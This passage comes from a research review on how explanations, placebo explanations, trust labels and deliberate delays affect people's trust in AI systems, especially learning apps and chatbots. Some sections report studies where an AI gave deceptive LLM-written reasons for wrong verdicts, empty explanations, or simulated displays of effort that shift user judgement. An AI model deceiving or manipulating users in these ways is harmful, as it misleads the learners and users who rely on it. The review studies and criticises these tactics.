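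Eiband and colleagues worried that companies could use placebo explanations to deceive users, but they also thought an app could use them honestly, as placeholders for new users until it has enough data for real explanations. A learning app could instead display "We don't know your level yet, so this exercise is a guess," which is just as short and helps the learner judge how much weight to give the recommendation.

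### Bad explanations that did not raise trust

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, report what looks like the opposite result. They showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated AI that was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. A third of the students saw only the labels. Another third also saw highlights on features that distinguish the animals, such as ears and snouts, supposedly marking what the AI had used. The rest saw highlights on background trees or nondescript patches of fur.

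The students then looked at 50 new pictures and predicted whether the AI would label each one correctly. Those who saw the odd highlights expected more mistakes than either of the other groups, even though they had watched an equally accurate AI. When asked directly how accurate the AI was, they also gave a lower figure than the group without highlights. The sensible highlights did not raise either estimate above that of the group without highlights.

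"Meaningless" here means something different from "empty". Nourani and colleagues note that a strange highlight can be faithful, because an image classifier may use the grass behind a dog. They conclude that people tended not to trust what they did not understand, but the students may have understood the highlights well enough. A program that recognises dogs by the grass could do well on 40 pictures and then fail on a dog indoors, so it was reasonable to expect more mistakes on new pictures. If the highlights had been faithful, the students would have learned something useful from them.

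*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) studied explanations that sounded good but were invented. The researchers gave 80 people the lyrics and short recordings of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries and asked whether each had come first or last. Participants then saw an AI's predictions, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read an explanation for each prediction. The researchers produced these by picking a line of the lyrics at random and having ChatGPT write a justification that treated that line as decisive.

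Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 without. The difference of 7.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so it doesn't show that the false explanations discouraged switching. The true effect could be a large decrease, a moderate increase or nothing. An experiment would need roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. On average, both groups accepted only 8% of the suggestions that contradicted their first answer.

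The results of the trust questionnaire were slightly different. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median score was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, but only 31 people filled in the questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. The researchers had told participants that the AI used only the artist's name, country and lyrics, but nobody mentioned that some explanations contradicted this by praising the singer's delivery.

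### Why the results differ

A recent experiment helps distinguish between the possible reasons, although it had no placebo group. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a post. They had each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI. Three scores were accurate and three were far too low. Half the participants also saw bar charts of how factors such as grades and language skills had affected the score. For the wrong scores, the researchers distorted the charts too, so that fluent English could appear as a weakness. They hoped people would compare the chart with the CV and notice the error.

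When the score was wrong, people who had seen a chart gave ratings closer to that score than people who had not. When the score was accurate, the charts made little difference to ratings. They also made people feel they understood the system better, but did not raise their reported trust in it.

| Experiment | Explanation | Opinion of the AI | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | Empty reasons | Higher trust than with no explanation | 4 of 10 chose the salad, against 0 of 10 |
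| Nourani and colleagues | Highlights on irrelevant parts of a picture | Lower estimates of accuracy | Not measured |
| Spillner and colleagues | Plausible but invented reasons | Slightly higher trust among the few who answered | 7 of 40 switched at least once, against 10 of 40 |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Charts that the CV contradicted | No clear change in trust | Ratings closer to the wrong scores |

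Sample size explains part of the disagreement. The song-contest experiment was too small to contradict the nutrition experiment, and its questionnaire results lean in the same direction.

The results probably depend more on whether people can see that an explanation is wrong. An empty reason gives them nothing to disagree with, but if an AI highlights a tree to explain why it identified a dog, anyone who knows what a dog looks like can see the mistake at a glance. Spotting the flaw took more work in the other two experiments, where participants had to remember what data the AI used or compare five bars with a CV. A learning app's false message about learning styles is even harder to check, so it should affect users more like the nutrition app's empty reasons than like the misplaced highlights, though none of these experiments tested such a message.

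The experiments also differed in whether explanations affected behaviour or reported trust. In the hiring experiment, explanations changed what people did but not how much trust they reported. In the song contest, people reported slightly more trust with explanations but did not follow the AI more often. A company that used only a questionnaire could therefore miss a harmful effect on behaviour or worry about one that does not exist.

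It may also matter whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after they decide. Participants in the song contest committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and Spillner and colleagues suspect that this made them reluctant to switch. Users of the nutrition app saw the recommendation before they chose. In a learning app, exercise recommendations usually arrive before the learner has picked an exercise, as in the nutrition app, while corrections arrive after the learner has answered, as in the song contest. An empty explanation could therefore influence what learners practise more than whether they accept a correction, which would also fit the photocopier pattern.

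The hiring experiment leaves open why the distorted charts were convincing. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a chart may have convinced participants. But the distorted charts also supplied apparent evidence for a low score, and participants may have believed it. A third group shown an empty statement, such as "The algorithm has considered all relevant factors", would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

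### False reasons for false claims

Those experiments concern explanations of how an AI reached its result. A chatbot tutor can also give false reasons for a false statement about the subject it is teaching. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested such reasons on 589 people, who made 11,780 ratings of news headlines. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then told them whether the headline was true or false, sometimes wrongly, and they could change their rating. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw reasons for it written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

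Even without reasons, wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding false reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict alone therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the shift in each case.

The researchers also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not registered this comparison in advance. The difference may arise because ratings had more room to move toward the wrong answer, rather than because lies are more convincing. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can move up by only half a point after an honest explanation that it is true, but can move down by 3.5 points after a deceptive explanation that it is false.

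They also compared logically valid arguments with invalid ones. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the reasons are. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a learner that *Käse*, the German word for cheese, is feminine. The argument "Because all German nouns ending in -e are feminine" is valid but has a false premise. "Because German has three genders" is true but does not support the conclusion, so it is much like a placebo explanation.

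When the AI called a false headline true, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower with invalid arguments than with valid ones. This is evidence that people don't accept all reasons equally. But when the AI called a true headline false, there was no significant difference between valid and invalid arguments. The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise bad logic, but this would not protect a beginner from the first argument about *Käse*, because its logic is sound and recognising that it is wrong requires knowing some German.

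People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less affected than others. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when the AI gave deceptive reasons. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people may have overestimated their knowledge, but did not test what participants knew. The researchers also generated several explanations for each headline and kept the ones that ranked best. GPT-3's typical output may therefore have been less persuasive, although later models write far more fluently.

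### Belief in help that does not exist

A description of an AI can affect people even when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, recruited 369 people to unscramble words and analysed the results of 255. Most of those excluded had failed questions about the instructions. The researchers told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty of the puzzles, a second that the puzzles would become easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI would adjust them by using a webcam to track heart rate and facial expressions. In reality, everyone received the same 20 puzzles in random order.

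The simple story about mistakes raised people's expectations of how well they would do, but the more impressive webcam story did not raise them significantly. Neither story improved performance. People solved 71% of the puzzles without any promised help, 71% with the story about mistakes and 68% with the webcam story, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Solving the puzzles did not correct the false belief. After 20 puzzles chosen without regard to their mistakes, people who had read the story about mistakes still rated their own performance higher than the group without a story did. They also agreed more that the puzzles had adapted to them, with an average of 4.3 out of 7 against 3.5. The puzzles varied in length, so an easy one would sometimes follow a mistake by chance. Kosch and colleagues think people may have given these coincidences more weight than the times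 when nothing changed. The same could happen in a learning app that claims to adapt but picks exercises at random.

In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with no promised help and 40 with the imaginary webcam AI, in varying order. This time the webcam story raised expectations.

| Average out of 40 puzzles | No promised help | Imaginary AI |
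|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people expected to solve | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| Puzzles they solved | 24.3 | 24.5 |

People expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI, but their results were practically the same. The statistical analysis favoured no difference in performance over some difference by almost eight to one. The false description made people's forecasts more accurate, because without it they had underestimated how well they would do. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that a description of the system was true.

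One hint that belief might affect performance is that people whose expectations rose most with the imaginary AI also tended to improve most with it. The correlation was modest (0.28), and the researchers did not control how much each person's expectations rose, so something else, such as how alert people felt before each round, could have affected both expectations and performance.

Warnings may do little to lower such expectations. In a later letter-recognition experiment by Kloft and colleagues (2024), people still expected a non-existent AI to help them even when it was described negatively.

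Kosch and colleagues conclude that researchers who evaluate AI systems need placebo controls, as in drug trials. If a company tests its adaptive exercises by comparing learners who know their app is adaptive with learners who know theirs is ordinary, the first group may give higher ratings because it expected more. A fairer comparison would tell both groups that the exercises adapt, adapt them for only one, and give everyone the same test at the end. The researchers would need to tell the learners about the deception afterwards.

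## Studies of students on learning platforms

Most of the experiments described so far gave people tasks in which they had no stake, such as planning meals for an imaginary mother. Other researchers have tested explanations on students who were practising maths, waiting for a grade or revising for an exam, which is closer to how learners experience an explanation panel. Most of these studies are small, and they measure how students feel about a system far more often than what they know about it.

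### Three panels on a maths platform

Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, compared real, placebo and missing explanations on the Belgian platform Wiski. This earlier version did not yet use the 70% rule. Pupils and exercises had Elo ratings, and the program chose exercises in three steps:

1. It added 50 points to the pupil's rating, so that the exercises would be slightly challenging, and picked the seven exercises with ratings closest to the total.
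2. For each of the seven, it predicted how many attempts the pupil would need. It found up to 40 pupils who had solved the exercise and whose record on earlier exercises was similar, then took a weighted average of their attempts.
3. It recommended the three exercises with the fewest predicted attempts.

The real explanation began, "Wiski thinks that your current level matches that of this exercise!" It then gave a prediction, such as "you will need 1 or 2 attempts to answer exercise 4 correctly", and a bar chart showed how many attempts similar pupils had needed. The placebo panel read, "Exercise X is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated." The third panel only labelled the exercise as recommended.

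The real explanation was largely faithful. It reported the prediction the program had used, which changed with the pupil and the exercise. It was slightly wrong about the level, since the program aimed a little higher. It also left out that the program favored the easiest of the seven candidates.

The 37 participants were 13 to 18 years old. Twelve saw the real explanation, 12 the placebo and 13 no explanation. Each solved five exercises, saw the panel after every one, and then filled in a questionnaire. The questionnaire included a direct question about whether they trusted Wiski to recommend maths exercises. A broader trust score averaged three things: beliefs about Wiski's competence, goodwill and honesty; intention to return; and whether Wiski gave enough explanation.

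Pupils given real explanations scored significantly higher on the broader trust measure than both other groups. A randomly chosen pupil from this group would outscore one from either of the others about 76% of the time. Their answers to the direct question about trust were not significantly higher. Ooge and colleagues conclude that a single question cannot capture all sides of trust. They add that most pupils trusted the platform anyway, perhaps because of its exercises or appearance.

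Another possible reason is that the broader score partly measures whether pupils had noticed an explanation. A third of it comes from the question about whether Wiski explained enough. One of the competence questions is whether Wiski takes the pupil's level into account. It does, and pupils had just read this in the real panel, so a pupil who agreed may have learned a fact about the system rather than come to trust it more. The researchers also made 16 comparisons with the real-explanation group. After a strict correction for that number, the only difference that remains significant is that pupils with real explanations were more satisfied with the amount of explanation than pupils with none.

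The placebo group did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on any part of the questionnaire, whereas placebo explanations had raised trust in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app. With groups of 12 and 13, the standard error of a difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. The observed differences in trust were close to zero, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly one standard deviation to a rise of the same size. An experiment of this size would fail to detect an effect of half a standard deviation almost four times in five. The result is evidence against an effect as large as the one in the nutrition app, which was roughly two standard deviations.

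The pupils' clicks followed a different pattern. After each exercise, they could accept a recommendation or choose from the full list. Pupils who saw no explanations accepted fewer recommendations than pupils who saw real explanations or the placebo. The evidence for the placebo's effect is weak. The reported probability of such a difference arising by chance is 3.9%, but that counts only differences in the expected direction, and counting both directions would about double it. Still, if the placebo did get pupils to start exercises without raising their reported trust, that would fit the photocopier experiment, in which an empty reason seemed to work for small favours.

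Accepting a recommendation was not necessarily the better choice. The full list labelled every exercise as easy, average or hard, and the researchers suggest that pupils without explanations may have opened it because the labels served as a kind of explanation. If so, the placebo kept some pupils away from a page that was more informative than the panel.

Pupils' written comments show that they read the same sentence differently, but not how common each reading was. One pupil dismissed the placebo explanation, writing "Wiski just says calculated by the algorithm", while another wrote "thus I trust the algorithm". Two pupils who had seen no explanation seemed to believe they had received one.

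### A picture of the pupil's own progress

In the 2023 follow-up, Ooge and colleagues let some pupils influence the difficulty of their exercises. Of 76 pupils aged 12 to 17, 71 completed the questionnaire. They all solved three pairs of exercises. One group had no control. A second group could move a slider after each pair to ask for easier or harder exercises, which changed their rating by up to 10%. A third group had the slider and saw a line chart of how their answers and the slider had changed their level.

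| Difference on a 7-point scale | Slider, compared with neither | Slider and chart, compared with neither | Slider and chart, compared with slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about trust | 0.00 | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| Broader trust score | +0.15 | +0.55 | +0.40 |
| Perceived transparency | +0.29 | +1.04 | +0.74 |

The differences in the first column could be due to chance, while those in the other two are statistically significant. Control alone therefore did not detectably change trust, but the chart raised it.

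The chart arguably informed pupils, since it showed the estimate that Wiski used to choose exercises and how the slider affected that estimate. But it made Wiski seem better-intentioned without making it seem significantly more competent or honest. The researchers point out that most pupils saw their line go up, which may explain why they thought the platform meant well. About half the answers to one of the three transparency questions were negative, which the researchers take as a sign that pupils did not see the chart as giving a reason for particular recommendations.

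Pupils could also easily mistake a rising line for progress in maths. One who had not seen the chart thought it would be useful "because then you know how you are progressing". If Wiski's estimates had been accurate, gains from right answers and losses from wrong ones would have cancelled out on average. Six exercises are too few for much improvement, so the lines probably rose mainly because the initial ratings were inaccurate. Pupils had chosen their own starting level, and teachers had estimated the difficulty of the exercises. In the group with the chart, the average rating rose by 135 points, of which 37 came from pupils using the slider to ask for harder exercises.

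The experiment cannot show whether the chart informed pupils or only pleased them, because it relied on how well they thought they understood the recommendations. In a better test, pupils would predict how a given move of the slider would change the next exercises. Researchers would also compare pupils whose lines rose with pupils whose lines fell, since a chart that informs should be as useful to the second group.

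Later interviews suggest that pupils prefer encouraging pictures to explanatory ones. In *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2025) asked six pupils to think aloud while they used a prototype. To explain its recommendations, the prototype plotted exercises as dots in order of difficulty and marked the pupil's level among them. All six found the plot unclear at first. One mistook the dots for other learners and thought the app was comparing pupils with their peers. A second chart showed how far the pupil's level would rise after solving the whole series correctly. Five of the six understood it, and two called it motivating. Teachers and education technology professionals had also judged this kind of chart the most valuable part of an earlier design. It may well motivate pupils, but it always shows a rise because it shows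 only what happens if they succeed.

### Disappointing grades

Learners have more reason to read an explanation when the system has given them bad news. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course who had written an essay for other participants to grade. They also graded their own essays. Software combined the peers' grades and adjusted the result, because some graders are harsher or less accurate than others. Each learner then saw one of three messages, assigned at random:

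- The short message gave the final grade and described it as "the grade you received from your peers". This was inaccurate as well as brief, since the software had adjusted the grade.
- The medium message explained that the software had corrected for graders' bias and accuracy, using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades".
- The long message added the individual grades from peers and showed how the software had adjusted them.

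Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points above their final grade. The trust score, from 0 to 6, averaged learners' answers on how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly.

| Average trust | Short message | Medium message | Long message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed learners | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
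| Other learners | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

The amount of detail did not significantly affect trust overall. But disappointed learners trusted the system much less than others did after the short and long messages, and about as much after the medium one. Kizilcec concludes that people whose expectations are met pay little attention to explanations, while those who feel let down look for a reason and may accept the result if the procedure seems fair.

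This conclusion is plausible, but the groups were small, and the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 among disappointed learners is a little under two standard errors. The gap closed partly because the other learners trusted the system less after the medium message than after the short one, although that difference may be due to chance.

Kizilcec offers two reasons why the long message lowered trust. The extra numbers may have confused learners, who rated their understanding lower than after the medium message. Because understanding was part of the trust score, confusion would have lowered the score even if learners' confidence in the grading had not changed. Alternatively, the individual grades may have drawn attention away from the fair procedure and back to the disappointing result.

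Some learners may also have had good reason to be suspicious. They could see the individual grades, so they could tell whether their peers had disagreed widely or whether the software had lowered their grade. Peer grades are sometimes wrong; in earlier research that Kizilcec cites, only 66% of typical peer grades fell within 10% of the instructor's grade. If the long message helped learners doubt unreliable grades, it informed them better than the medium one did. To find out, researchers would have to compare trust with the accuracy of each grade, which this study did not do.

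The study did not include a placebo message, such as "our algorithm has made your grade fair". It therefore cannot show whether the medium message restored trust by telling students something useful (that software had corrected for harsh graders) or merely by reassuring them.

### Explanations that describe the learner

*Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations improve learning in a Japanese high school. A program identified the mathematical concepts each problem required, estimated how well each pupil had mastered them, and recommended the five problems expected to help most. Pupils in three classes saw a panel with their estimated mastery of each concept, the difficulty of each problem and the improvement expected from it. Four other classes received recommendations without explanations. The pupils, aged 15 to 16, used the system over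 a short holiday before a school test.

An earlier analysis in *Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation* by Dai, Takami and colleagues (2022) found that pupils given explanations clicked on 26% of the recommendations they saw, compared with 15% for pupils without explanations. Their ratings of the recommendations were not significantly higher. The 2024 analysis selected pupils differently and found a smaller gap in clicks, 17.5% against 12.6%, which was not statistically significant.

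The 2024 paper also compared pupils' positions relative to their year group on a test two months earlier and on the test after the holiday. On average, pupils with explanations moved up by 0.13 standard deviations and the others moved down by the same amount. Both groups solved about 28 problems, so extra practice does not explain the difference. Dai and colleagues suggest that the panel helped pupils see their weak points and choose problems accordingly.

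The evidence for this improvement is fragile. The improvement was only just significant in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The researchers assigned whole classes to each version but analysed pupils as if they were independent. If only 5% of the variation in improvement came from differences between classes, such as better teaching, the standard error would be over 40% larger. The analysis also covered just 158 of the 276 pupils who took part, including 65% of those with explanations and 51% of the rest. The study is worth repeating with many more classes, because a quarter of a standard deviation would be a considerable improvement from a panel.

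In the survey analysis of 69 pupils, those given explanations did not report significantly more trust or a better understanding of why the system had chosen their problems. If the learning gain is real, it may have come from what the panel showed about the pupils rather than about the AI.

Other studies of visible learner models fit this idea. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Long and Aleven in which a visible model had a positive effect in an algebra tutor designed to improve self-assessment, and a preliminary study of job-interview training with similar results. Abdi and colleagues found that a visible model improved students' understanding of recommendations and their trust in them.

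Trust can conflict with learners' ability to correct a system's model of them. Conati and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutoring system more when they could not change its assessment of them. Mabbott and Bull found that learners were less comfortable with full control over the model than with only suggesting changes. A company that wanted to maximise trust might therefore remove the button that lets learners correct mistakes in the model. Letting them suggest corrections instead could avoid this conflict.

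### Explained hints in a tutoring system

Conati and colleagues built the most detailed panel in any of these studies. Their software teaches university students an algorithm for problems such as timetabling, in which every choice must satisfy certain constraints, and gives hints about how to study. The researchers derived weighted rules linking habits to learning from the records of 110 earlier users. One rule, for example, linked frequent use of the reset button to poor results.

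In one example, a student's behaviour matched rules worth 432 of the 1,383 points associated with lower learning and none of the 376 points associated with higher learning, so the software predicted that the student would learn little. It displayed the hint "use reset less", which scored 98, over two others that scored 87 and 18. Students could click "Why am I delivered this hint?" to open up to six pages, which included these figures. The panel was faithful to the software's calculations, but the researchers left out the most complicated ones.

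They compared 24 students who opened the explanations with 17 who used the software without them.

| Outcome | Result with explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust in the hints | Significantly higher |
| Perceived helpfulness of the hints | Significantly higher |
| Wish to have the hints again | Significantly higher |
| Students' own rating of whether they understood why they got hints | No significant difference |
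| Share of the possible improvement achieved between tests | 49%, against 45% without explanations (not significant) |

A faithful explanation seems to have raised trust without clearly improving understanding or learning. The sample was too small to rule out either improvement, and the results are compatible with a learning gain of up to about three quarters of a standard deviation.

The increase in trust may also be exaggerated. The researchers left out six students who had access to explanations but never opened them, some of whom said they did not need or like the hints. Students with the same attitude remained in the group without access, where they could lower the average trust. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem.

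Students spent an average of 38.5 seconds on explanations per hint, and nobody opened the page on how the software had calculated a hint's rank. With explanations, less conscientious students tended to learn more and more conscientious students tended to learn less, so Conati and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the individual. But they tested 11 personal characteristics, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about a third of the time.

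### Labels that vouch for AI material

Some learning material is labelled as checked by a person. The label does not explain how the AI works, but it may give students a better reason for trust than a description of an algorithm would. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university. For the second half of the course, students received AI-generated podcasts, question-and-answer sheets and study guides labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". A named teaching assistant had checked everything against the course documents.

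Dang and Nguyen compared exam marks for the two halves of the course with those of the previous year, when neither half had the new material. The share of marks below 60% fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in the second half, which had the material, and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in the first half, which did not. The second half therefore improved by 24.7 percentage points relative to the first, but almost half of that difference comes from the decline in the first half. Dang and Nguyen cannot rule out that students shifted revision time to the part with new material. They also cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the material, because all of the material carried the label.

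The evidence on how students understood the label comes from a research assistant's notes on informal interviews and feedback from 36 of them. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the graduate teaching assistant. Another said that verification "made me more critical, not less". Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label encouraged students to engage with the material without ending their scrutiny, but some comments suggest that it reduced that scrutiny. One student had been "half-listening, waiting for a mistake" and relaxed after learning of the check. Another could concentrate on understanding "rather than fact-checking".

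Students can reasonably relax if the assistant has done the work well, and doing so frees time for learning. Relaxing becomes dangerous if the checks get worse while the label stays the same. Dang and Nguyen warn that this could happen as universities produce more AI material without allowing more time to check it, and they recommend recording who checked what and when. A learning app could publish the same information beside its label. Researchers could then plant a few errors in labelled and unlabelled material and count how many students notice.

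### Material tailored to students' interests

Apps can also win trust by seeming to know the learner. In *Flawed but Memorable*, Bernstein and Sibia (2026) interviewed ten computing students about AI-generated explanations of two programming concepts. Each student read standard technical explanations and analogies based on their own hobbies. These texts explained the subject rather than the AI's decisions, but the students knew the analogies had been made for them.

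One student said they became "less critical about it because I could trust it more". Another said the tailoring "actually made me trust them less" and preferred to reveal as little as possible to an AI. A third said that they could see when an analogy was going wrong because they already knew the concepts, and that tailoring had not increased their trust.

Knowledge of the hobby also helped. One text compared a linked list, a chain of items that each point to the next, to islands in the comic series *One Piece*. A student who knew the series objected that the route in the comic returns to the first island, while the list in question has an end. Someone unfamiliar with the comic could not have noticed this mismatch. An analogy from a familiar field may therefore be easier to check as well as more appealing.

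These are interviews with ten volunteers, so they show that both reactions occur but not which is more common. People may also be poor judges of how critically they read. All of the tailored texts and none of the standard ones were analogies, so some reactions may have been to the format. All ten students had already passed a course on the concepts, so none were beginners.

### What the researchers measured

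| Study | Trust | Following or using the material | Understanding of the system | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ooge and colleagues, 37 pupils | Questionnaire | Clicks | Pupils' own opinion | Not measured |
| Ooge and colleagues, 76 pupils | Questionnaire | Not measured | Pupils' own opinion | Not measured |
| Kizilcec | Questionnaire | Not measured | Learners' own opinion | Not measured |
| Dai and colleagues | Questionnaire | Clicks and answers | Pupils' own opinion | School tests |
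| Conati and colleagues | Questionnaire | Use of explanations | Students' own opinion | Tests before and after |
| Dang and Nguyen | Interviews | Use of materials | Not measured | Exam marks |
| Bernstein and Sibia | Interviews | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

None of the studies asked students to predict what the system would do next, and none measured whether an explanation panel helped them reject bad recommendations or wrong corrections. Bernstein and Sibia's students found flaws in analogies about programming, but not in a system's decisions about the students themselves.

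The first Wiski experiment could have included such a test with little extra effort. The platform could occasionally have recommended an exercise that was far too hard and accurately predicted that the pupil would need five attempts. Pupils with the real panel would have had a reason to decline the exercise, while those with the placebo would have seen the same sentence as always.

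## Experiments with "analysing" messages and delayed answers

An activity message appears for a few seconds before a result, when the learner has little else to look at. Most of the evidence on these messages comes from travel sites, dating sites and general chatbots. Researchers have varied how long people wait, what the screen shows during the wait, or both.

### Why visible effort raises perceived value

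People who cannot judge the quality of a service often judge the effort behind it. A client may not know whether a lawyer's advice is good, but can see how long the lawyer spent on it. Customers may also feel grateful to a company that seems to have worked hard for them. Websites show few signs of effort because they return results quickly and nobody appears to do any work.

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether a website could make up for this by displaying its work. Their websites only simulated a search. They call the effect the labour illusion because the appearance of effort is enough to produce it.

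In the first of five experiments, 266 people looked up the same trip on a travel site. Some got the results at once, while others waited between 10 and 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone received identical flights. They then rated the site's value on a 7-point scale that combined its quality, their wish to use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve. The average was 5.36 with the list and 4.96 with the plain bar, a difference of almost half a standard deviation. Longer waits generally lowered the ratings in both groups.

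In the second experiment, 118 people tried two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose.

| Share who preferred the slow site | 30-second wait | 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Display of work | 62% | 63% |
| Plain progress bar | 42% | 23% |

The display clearly made people more willing to wait. The evidence that most people prefer a slow site with a display to an instant one is weaker. If the groups were of similar size, about 60 people saw the display, and 62 or 63% of them is only about two standard errors above half.

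### Gratitude and the amount of work

Buell and Norton's third experiment, with 143 people, tested whether the display worked by showing people how much the site did for them. Before a 30-second wait, some participants saw a list of about 100 sites that the program was preparing to search. They later guessed that it had searched 53 sites on average, while people who had watched the live display guessed 28. Yet the list group rated the site 4.49, compared with 5.13 from the live-display group and 3.82 from people who saw only a progress bar. Watching the work seems to have mattered more than believing there was a lot of it.

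The researchers attribute the effect to reciprocity. They argue that the display makes people think the site is working hard for them, which makes them grateful, and that gratitude raises their opinion of the service. The ratings of effort, gratitude and value were correlated as this predicts. But participants rated the site's value before answering the questions about effort and gratitude, so some may have reported more gratitude because they already liked the site. One of the gratitude questions even asked how positive they felt toward the company. A stronger test would vary gratitude directly, for instance by showing some people the same amount of work done for another customer.

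The fourth experiment varied the apparent amount of work. All 116 participants waited 30 seconds while the site supposedly searched either 3 or 36 other sites. The display raised the average rating from 4.46 to 4.89, and the number of sites made no significant difference. The display raised ratings by 0.69 points with 36 sites and 0.21 with 3, but the experiment was too small to establish that these effects differ.

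### Long waits and poor results

In the last experiment, 280 people chose the traits they wanted in a partner on an invented dating site. Everyone received a fictional match with a compatibility score of 96.4%, but the photograph varied in attractiveness. The display of work showed the participant's chosen traits in turn while a counter ran through 127 possible matches.

| Rating of the site (1 to 7) | Attractive photo | Unattractive photo |
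|---|---|---|
| Instant result | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| 15 seconds, plain bar | 3.05 | 3.23 |
| 15 seconds, display of work | 4.06 | 2.47 |
| 30 seconds, plain bar | 3.11 | 2.58 |
| 30 seconds, display of work | 3.42 | 2.10 |

When the match was unattractive, people rated the dating site significantly lower after watching it work than after an instant result. Buell and Norton conclude that visible effort backfires when the outcome is poor, because people blame the service for trying hard and failing. The evidence for a benefit with an attractive match was weaker, since the advantage (4.06 versus 3.34) could be due to chance, and most of it had gone after 30 seconds. On the travel site, the benefit started to decline only after 30 seconds, and Buell and Norton suggest this is because people are used to flight searches taking longer.

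Learners often can't judge their results at a glance, as the dating site's users could, so a display of effort may raise their opinion of poor results as well as good ones. It would lower their opinion mainly of results they dislike, such as a low mark, even if those results are accurate.

### Slower chatbots

*The Labor Illusion* concerns displays that describe work. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* tested whether a delay has an effect without any such description. Tan, Nov and colleagues gave 240 American adults three writing or advice tasks and a chatbot to help with them. Participants saw only a pulsing cursor until the chatbot began to answer, which took 2, 9 or 20 seconds depending on their group.

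People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. They also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did, at 6.19 against 6.44. According to the paper's abstract, they found the answers less useful than the 20-second group did too, but that difference was not statistically significant. The result for thoughtfulness would barely remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven ratings, and the one for usefulness would not.

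The delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings (clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trustworthiness and whether the answers met expectations). It also made no significant difference to how demanding people found the tasks, how many prompts they wrote, or how often they copied text or started a new chat. The type of task mattered more to behaviour, with people writing about six prompts for the writing tasks and five for the advice tasks.

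Participants wrote their own prompts and GPT-4o, the chatbot's language model, answered them live. The content therefore varied, although Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* reports that it was identical at every speed. Every group used the same model, so the delay is still the most likely cause of the difference in perceived thoughtfulness. The lack of planted errors is a more serious gap, because people may have copied text equally often in every group and still have been less critical of slow answers.

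### The dispute over deliberate delay

Tan and colleagues argue that designers should choose a delay to suit the task instead of always minimising it. They suggest that writing assistants could delay finished answers so that people do not dismiss them as shallow. For learning software, they suggest using the pause to ask a question such as "What would you expect the answer to include?"

The second suggestion relies on what designers call positive friction, a deliberate obstacle that helps the user. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of a waiting period that lets people cool off before a decision. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-designed delays helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice. Their own experiment offers little support for this, since only five of the 140 people who noticed and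 commented on a delay described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question. But nothing during the blank wait encouraged them to do so.

The paper also warns that deliberate delays can mislead. People who know little about a subject may be especially likely to trust slow answers too much, and users cannot easily check how long the processing really took. The researchers therefore recommend telling users about delays meant to influence them, or giving them control over the timing. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, the university's announcement of the research, also raises the question of whether users should know. Trust ratings did not rise with the delay, so the warning is inferred from the thoughtfulness ratings and earlier research. The inference is still reasonable, because people rated slower answers as more thoughtful even though the model had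 not changed.

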